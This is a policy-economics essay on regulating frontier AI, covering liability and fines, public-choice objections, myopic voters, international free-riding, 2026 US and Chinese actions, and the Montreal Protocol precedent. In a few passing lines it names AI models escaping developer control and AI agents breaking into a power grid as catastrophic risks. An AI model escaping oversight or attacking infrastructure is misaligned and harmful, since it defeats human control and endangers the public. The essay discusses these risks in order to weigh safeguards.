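Further state laws in 2026 included California's AB 1405, on AI auditors, and SB 813, on independent organisations that check AI systems, as well as Illinois's SB 315.

California's definition is narrower than the figures alone would indicate, because it covers only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Deaths caused by a model's bad medical advice would not count, however many there were.

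The American penalties look tiny compared with the harm. A $1m fine is a thousandth of California's $1bn threshold for a catastrophic event, and a five-millionth of the $5tn disaster in the example. The European maximum is much larger. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1bn.

But these fines are not meant to pay for a catastrophe, since victims can still sue for damages. A fine deters a company when it is larger than what the company gains by breaking the rule. Writing a safety report costs a large developer very little, so a $1m fine and some bad publicity may well be enough to make it publish one. The same fine would not make a developer spend $15bn on tests.

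Neither American law tries to do that. A developer writes its own safety plan, and California can fine it for failing to follow the plan, so a company worried about fines can promise less. Outsiders can read the plan and complain that it is weak, which helps somewhat, but the law does not set a minimum amount of testing.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about published information. They argue that if companies disclosed the same facts in the same form, insurers could set better premiums, investors could avoid reckless companies, and large customers could refuse to buy from them. A government could also buy only from developers that meet a safety standard. This could work well for faults that hurt customers. An airline would want to know about a chatbot that invents refund policies, but it has hardly any financial reason to pay more for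 a model that is slightly less likely to start an epidemic. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

The European law goes further by letting the European Commission restrict a dangerous model or order its developer to recall it. The developer of a frontier model has to test it and deal with the risks, but does not need anybody's permission to release it. For these models, Europe's approach therefore resembles the trials and approvals in Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model less closely than they think. A recall also comes too late if thousands of people have already copied the model.

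### How much does the mismatch justify?

The mismatch between profit and harm gives developers too little financial reason to be careful, but it doesn't determine how careful they should be. In the $20bn example, extra testing was worth its cost whether or not the release was a good idea. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about externalities and still oppose any delay longer than the testing takes.

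Some rules are worthwhile even for people who think the danger is small. Suppose the chance of the $5tn disaster is only 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $500m. Incident reports and outside evaluators that cost $5m would break even if they reduced that harm by 1%. A rule that stopped a release worth $60bn to society would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were at least about 1.2%. The case for licences and long pauses therefore depends far more on the disputed estimates of risk than the case for reporting and modest tests does.

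One objection to stricter rules is that they deprive people of benefits. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that higher costs could slow innovation and growth, and the people who would have gained are easy to forget because they never find out what they missed. The best reply is that a test usually only postpones these benefits. If a new model adds a tenth to the $172bn a year that American users get from AI, a three-month delay costs them about $4bn. Adding $15bn for testing brings the total to $19bn, less than the $25bn that halving the risk is worth in the example.

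The reply holds only if the delay costs little. If businesses and users in other countries lost three times as much from the delay as American users, the total cost would be about $32bn, and society would be better off without the test. A regulator that cares about lives should also count people who die waiting for a medicine, so it has to ask what each month of delay achieves.

Critics also say that regulation protects established companies. Anthropic can hire 50 people to write safety reports, but a start-up with 20 staff cannot. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as California does by applying its strictest duties only above $500m in revenue. This conflicts with Shavell's argument, because small companies are the least able to pay for a disaster and so most need rules. A start-up with $50m in cash and a model that can design a virus is more worrying than a chatbot company with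 $1bn in revenue.

A better answer is to base a developer's duties on what its model can do. A start-up would have no further duties if a basic test found no dangerous abilities in its model, but would face the same rules as Anthropic if the test did find them. Computing power used in training is a rough substitute for such a test. It is easy to measure, but becomes less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Governments could also pay for the tests, since the public gets most of the benefit.

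The third objection is that regulators do not know enough. They have fewer experts than the companies and struggle to match the salaries. By the time they have written a rule about one kind of model, developers may be selling another. Such a regulator could easily require useless paperwork and miss the real danger.

The regulator's lack of information is a good reason to avoid detailed instructions on how to build a model. It is a weaker objection to requiring tests, because the regulator can make developers produce the information it lacks and have outside evaluators check it. Judging whether a test is worth its cost is also easier than setting a tax. If the regulator sets the minimum standard too low, liability still gives developers some reason to do more, at least for accidents whose damage they could pay for. However, officials have incentives of their own and may not use these powers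 well.

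## Would governments represent the people at risk better than markets do?

The case for tests and audits assumed a regulator who wants what is best for everybody. Public choice, a branch of economics, assumes instead that politicians and officials, like company directors, look after their own interests. A minister wants to win the next election, and an official may want a bigger budget or a later job in the industry. Regulation is an improvement only if such people would do more than markets do for those a catastrophe would hurt.

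### The public-choice objection

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, applies this reasoning to AI. He expects leaders to ignore the harm from human extinction because nearly all of it would fall outside their own country's borders and after they have left office. They already borrow at the expense of later generations and subsidise fossil fuels. A company may look further ahead than a president with two years left, for the same reason the retiring farmer kept up his soil.

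Governments also tend to favour small, organised groups over large, scattered ones. Suppose a rule gives ten companies $100m each and costs 300 million people $5 each. Society loses $500m overall, but each company will pay for lobbyists, and hardly anybody will write to Congress about $5. Tabarrok points to a 2023 Senate hearing where senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the country singer Garth Brooks. One senator quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman about the end of humanity, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

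Tabarrok's most serious charge is that governments could make AI more dangerous. They regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to do the same with AI, restricting companies while developing it for war and surveillance. He adds that good intentions can backfire. Environmental campaigners won a powerful American law requiring reviews of new projects' effects, but he says it now exempts oil and gas and delays solar and wind farms.

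Broughel makes a similar criticism in *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He warns against writing rules before anybody understands the problem, and thinks companies often fix problems faster than regulators do when their own money or reputation is at stake. One of his examples is OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on keeping advanced AI under control. That example now counts against his argument, because OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year after announcing it.

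The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* says that the debate focuses on machines escaping control and neglects people who would misuse them. Rules for Californian companies would do little against a hostile government with its own model, but they could do a lot against a terrorist who needs one of those companies' models, as long as nobody can download an equally good one elsewhere.

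Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are also poor, but he wants a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve them. That standard is too high, since a rule is worth having if it does more good than harm on average. In the comments on his essay, David Mathers replied that a government can restrict OpenAI and still spend heavily on military AI, so military ambitions are no reason not to restrict OpenAI. Mathers added that slowing commercial research would also slow the military applications that depend on it. This seems right as long as companies do most of the basic research.

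Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes himself as sceptical of regulation in general but favours targeted rules on catastrophic risks.

### Who has a voice

The comparison with markets depends on whose interests are at stake. These are the ways in which different people can influence an American developer:

| | Through markets and courts | Through the American government |
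|---|---|---|
| American customers | They can stop buying, and sometimes sue | They can vote |
| Americans who do not use AI | They can sue after some kinds of harm | They can vote |
| People in other countries | They can stop buying, and sometimes sue | They cannot vote, though their own governments can bargain |
| Future people | None | None |

Governments' clearest advantage over markets is in representing Americans who do not use AI. These people cannot boycott a product they don't buy, but they can vote against a politician who ignores the danger, even before anybody has been hurt. A cleaner's vote also counts as much as a founder's, while the founder has far more influence in a market.

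Foreigners and future people gain much less from a shift from markets to governments, although governments may protect them incidentally while protecting their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley's calculation showed that measures against catastrophe can be worth their cost for living Americans alone. But politicians will take such measures only if they expect voters to reward them for prevention, and some evidence suggests that voters do not.

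### Why prevention wins few votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American voters respond to government spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness. Relief spending helps people after a flood or storm, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending pays for measures taken beforehand to reduce the damage, such as flood defences.

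They combined records of federal spending and disaster damage with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county. In simplified form, their equation is:

vote share = β₁ · damage + β₂ · relief + β₃ · preparedness + β₄ · previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The vote share is that of the president's party. Damage and both kinds of spending cover the three years before the election and are measured per person on a logarithmic scale. The county effect accounts for places that always vote for one party or always have floods, and the year effect accounts for national swings. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party does unusually well in a county that has recently received unusually large sums.

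The effect of raising spending from $1 to $10 a person is:

| Kind of spending | Change in the vote share of the president's party |
|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 percentage points |
| All preparedness | −0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 points |
| Relief for the community, such as clearing debris | −0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

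Healy and Malhotra estimate that a president's party gains one vote for roughly every $27,000 spent on disaster relief. Yet preparedness does far more good. Each dollar spent on it cut damage by about $7 over the next four years and by about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and only $195m on preparedness.

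Voters showed no response even to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so they don't seem to ignore preparedness merely because its benefits arrive after the president has left. The bottom two rows suggest that voters reward money that reaches them personally. If so, AI safety is at a disadvantage, because voters receive no money from an audit that prevents an epidemic.

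The result is less certain per dollar because the government spent so little on preparedness that the effect on votes is hard to measure. At the favourable end of the margin of error, a dollar of preparedness could win about as many votes as a dollar of relief. The $15 saving is also an average, so the next flood defence might save less. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that found more support for preparedness than legislators assume. Both studies could be right if people favour preparedness but seldom decide their vote on it.

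Governments have neglected prevention even after repeated warnings. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as outbreaks that showed how quickly a new germ could spread. In early 2020, many rich countries were still short of protective equipment and tests for Covid-19.

### Why countries wait for one another

Even a government whose voters wanted prevention might leave it to other countries. Suppose there are two countries, and testing every new model for three extra months costs a country $100bn, mostly in delayed benefits. The testing reduces the expected harm to the world by $150bn, but half of that harm would have fallen on the other country, so the country that tests avoids only $75bn of harm to itself.

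| Result for this country | If the other country tests | If the other country does not test |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | +$50bn | −$25bn |
| It does not test | +$75bn | $0 |

This country is $25bn better off if it doesn't test, whatever the other does. The other country is in the same position, so neither tests, although both would be $50bn better off if both did. With more countries, each would receive an even smaller share of the benefit from its own testing.

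If testing costs $50bn instead, a country that tests alone gains $25bn, so it has no reason to wait for others. Free-riding is therefore a strong explanation for why governments avoid long delays, but it does little to excuse them for not funding cheap measures, such as safety research, that a large country could justify for its own citizens.

Rivalry makes restraint harder, because a country that slows down may also lose its lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how policymakers in many countries have come to believe that removing safety oversight will make them secure by helping them win the race. He argues that AI's dangers to national security call for stronger rules. A model that escapes its developer's control may well do damage first in the country that built it. But his argument only partly answers the worry about falling behind, since a careful country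 could still face a careless rival with better weapons.

### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, each company is to set up safety controls, have an internal team check them, bring in independent outside auditors, and have a board committee read the results.

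Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text raises the possibility of making these steps law "over time". For now, a company that hired a lenient auditor would not be breaking the law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

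The accord fits the public-choice account fairly well. The companies it covers took part in the talks, and its terms require little of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Still, the president got several fierce rivals to accept the same duties on the same day, which none of them could have arranged alone.

Trump has refused to slow AI down. On the day of the accord, he said the country should not "stifle" it. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, he told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November that AI was almost entirely positive, though its bad sides needed care. He also said there that the United States opposed what he considered globalist regulation of AI.

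He has been more willing to talk to China. In September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, planned to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release, but did not say whether the channel was working yet.

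The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

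Bessent did report one substantive agreement, that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If both countries keep to this, it would reduce one of the dangers that worry Tabarrok. But neither can easily check what the other's weapons do, and they could disagree about which actions are major.

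The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on things that require little sacrifice and help each of them directly. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, so both governments would want a quick way to explain what had happened. Restraint is harder to agree on because it requires more sacrifice and mostly benefits others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

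### What the midterm elections changed

The American midterm elections of 3 November suggest that voters care more about AI than the study of disaster spending might imply. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. According to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, 56% of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

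That question combined two things, and much of the anger was about data centres. More than 30 local measures to restrict them passed. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 were in Ohio and that some only changed planning rules. A data centre is a large building near people's homes that may raise their electricity bills, so they can object to it without imagining a disaster. The election is therefore better evidence that voters punish politicians for visible local harms than that they reward them for preventing a catastrophe.

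Restrictions on data centres could slow AI down anyway. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. But developers can build abroad, and Google has announced a $15bn expansion in Malaysia. A county that bans a data centre spares its residents the noise, but they still face the risks from models trained elsewhere.

The results also count against the idea that organised interests always get their way. Elon Musk spent roughly $224m supporting Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Two funding groups that disagree about AI regulation had more mixed results. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

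| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63m | At least $54m |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still open |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It did help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary election, although it spent $8m against him and Public First spent $15m supporting him.

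Anthropic gave Public First at least $20m. The company may sincerely want rules that bind its rivals too, but it is also helping to choose the people who will regulate it, as a critic of regulation would expect. Voters who want strict rules may still be better off with Anthropic's support than if all the industry's money opposed them.

The new Congress can investigate AI companies and block the president's nominees, but Trump can veto its bills, so a strict federal AI law before 2029 seems unlikely. China's policy will probably not change much. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told VOA that the election would not fundamentally change how Beijing deals with the United States.

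### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Several countries have created institutions to represent future generations. Of those institutions that still exist, the Welsh one goes furthest. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and an independent Future Generations Commissioner reviews how well they do it. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's formal recommendations or publish their reasons for doing something else, but the commissioner cannot veto their decisions.

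The best-known case is a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1bn. The commissioner opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, against the advice of the inspector who led the public inquiry. But the first minister cited its cost as well as the harm to the environment, so he might have cancelled it without a commissioner. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school closure, because she thought the law set broad aims and did not give rights to individuals.

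Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term questions, including new technology, and reply to a report on the future that each government must write. The committee rarely handles legislation. It probably makes Finnish politicians better informed, but it is hard to name a decision it reversed.

The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. In it, governments promised to take the interests of later generations into account and to review their progress at a meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration is not binding, so nobody can enforce it against a government that allows a dangerous AI release.

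Stronger institutions have not lasted. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could demand information and ask for time to examine bills. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's post a few years later. Politicians can close an office that inconveniences them, and future people cannot vote to keep it open.

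An office like the Welsh one could still be useful for AI. It could ask a government to publish its reasons for letting a developer skip a test, so that journalists and current voters could debate them. This would help more when ministers had overlooked the future than when they had a strong reason to ignore it.

### What governments can do that markets cannot

Governments have powers that no customer, insurer or shareholder has. They can bind every developer in a country at once, act before anybody is hurt, and sign treaties with one another. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover a large part of the problem.

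The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed first to cut and later to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. A reply to Tabarrok's essay mentions the CFC bans among several rules that worked.

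People in every country gained from the ozone layer's recovery, including countries that did nothing, which gave governments a reason to free-ride. This was a less serious problem than it looked because the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. American officials estimated that acting would cost the country about $21bn. They put the benefit, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4tn if the United States acted alone and $3.6tn if other countries joined in.

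Other conditions helped too, and only some of them hold for frontier AI:

| What helped with CFCs | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Scientists could measure the damage | Not for a catastrophe, though smaller accidents give some warning |
| A large country gained by acting alone | Probably for research and modest tests, but less clearly for a long delay |
| A few companies made most of the product | Yes, until somebody releases an equally good model for free |
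| Producers could sell a substitute | Only partly, since a safer model may be slower to build or less useful |
| Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out | Possibly, by restricting advanced chips |
| The product had little military value | No |

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits on them in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. AI developers would likewise welcome a treaty more readily if safer models were easier to sell. Research that makes safety cheaper could therefore build political support for a treaty as well as help developers make models safer.

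The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are harder to copy for AI. The protocol offered normal trade to countries that joined, and money to help poorer members change. The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China, but mainly to stay ahead. China would have little reason to accept safety rules in return for chips if it expected those limits to continue anyway.

The military value of AI is probably the greatest obstacle to an agreement limiting it. Giving up CFCs meant fewer cheap refrigerators for a while, whereas a country that limits its AI may fear losing a war. That does not rule out an agreement. In the same year as the Montreal Protocol, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But inspectors would find it much harder to prove that nobody has kept a copy of an AI model than to count missiles.
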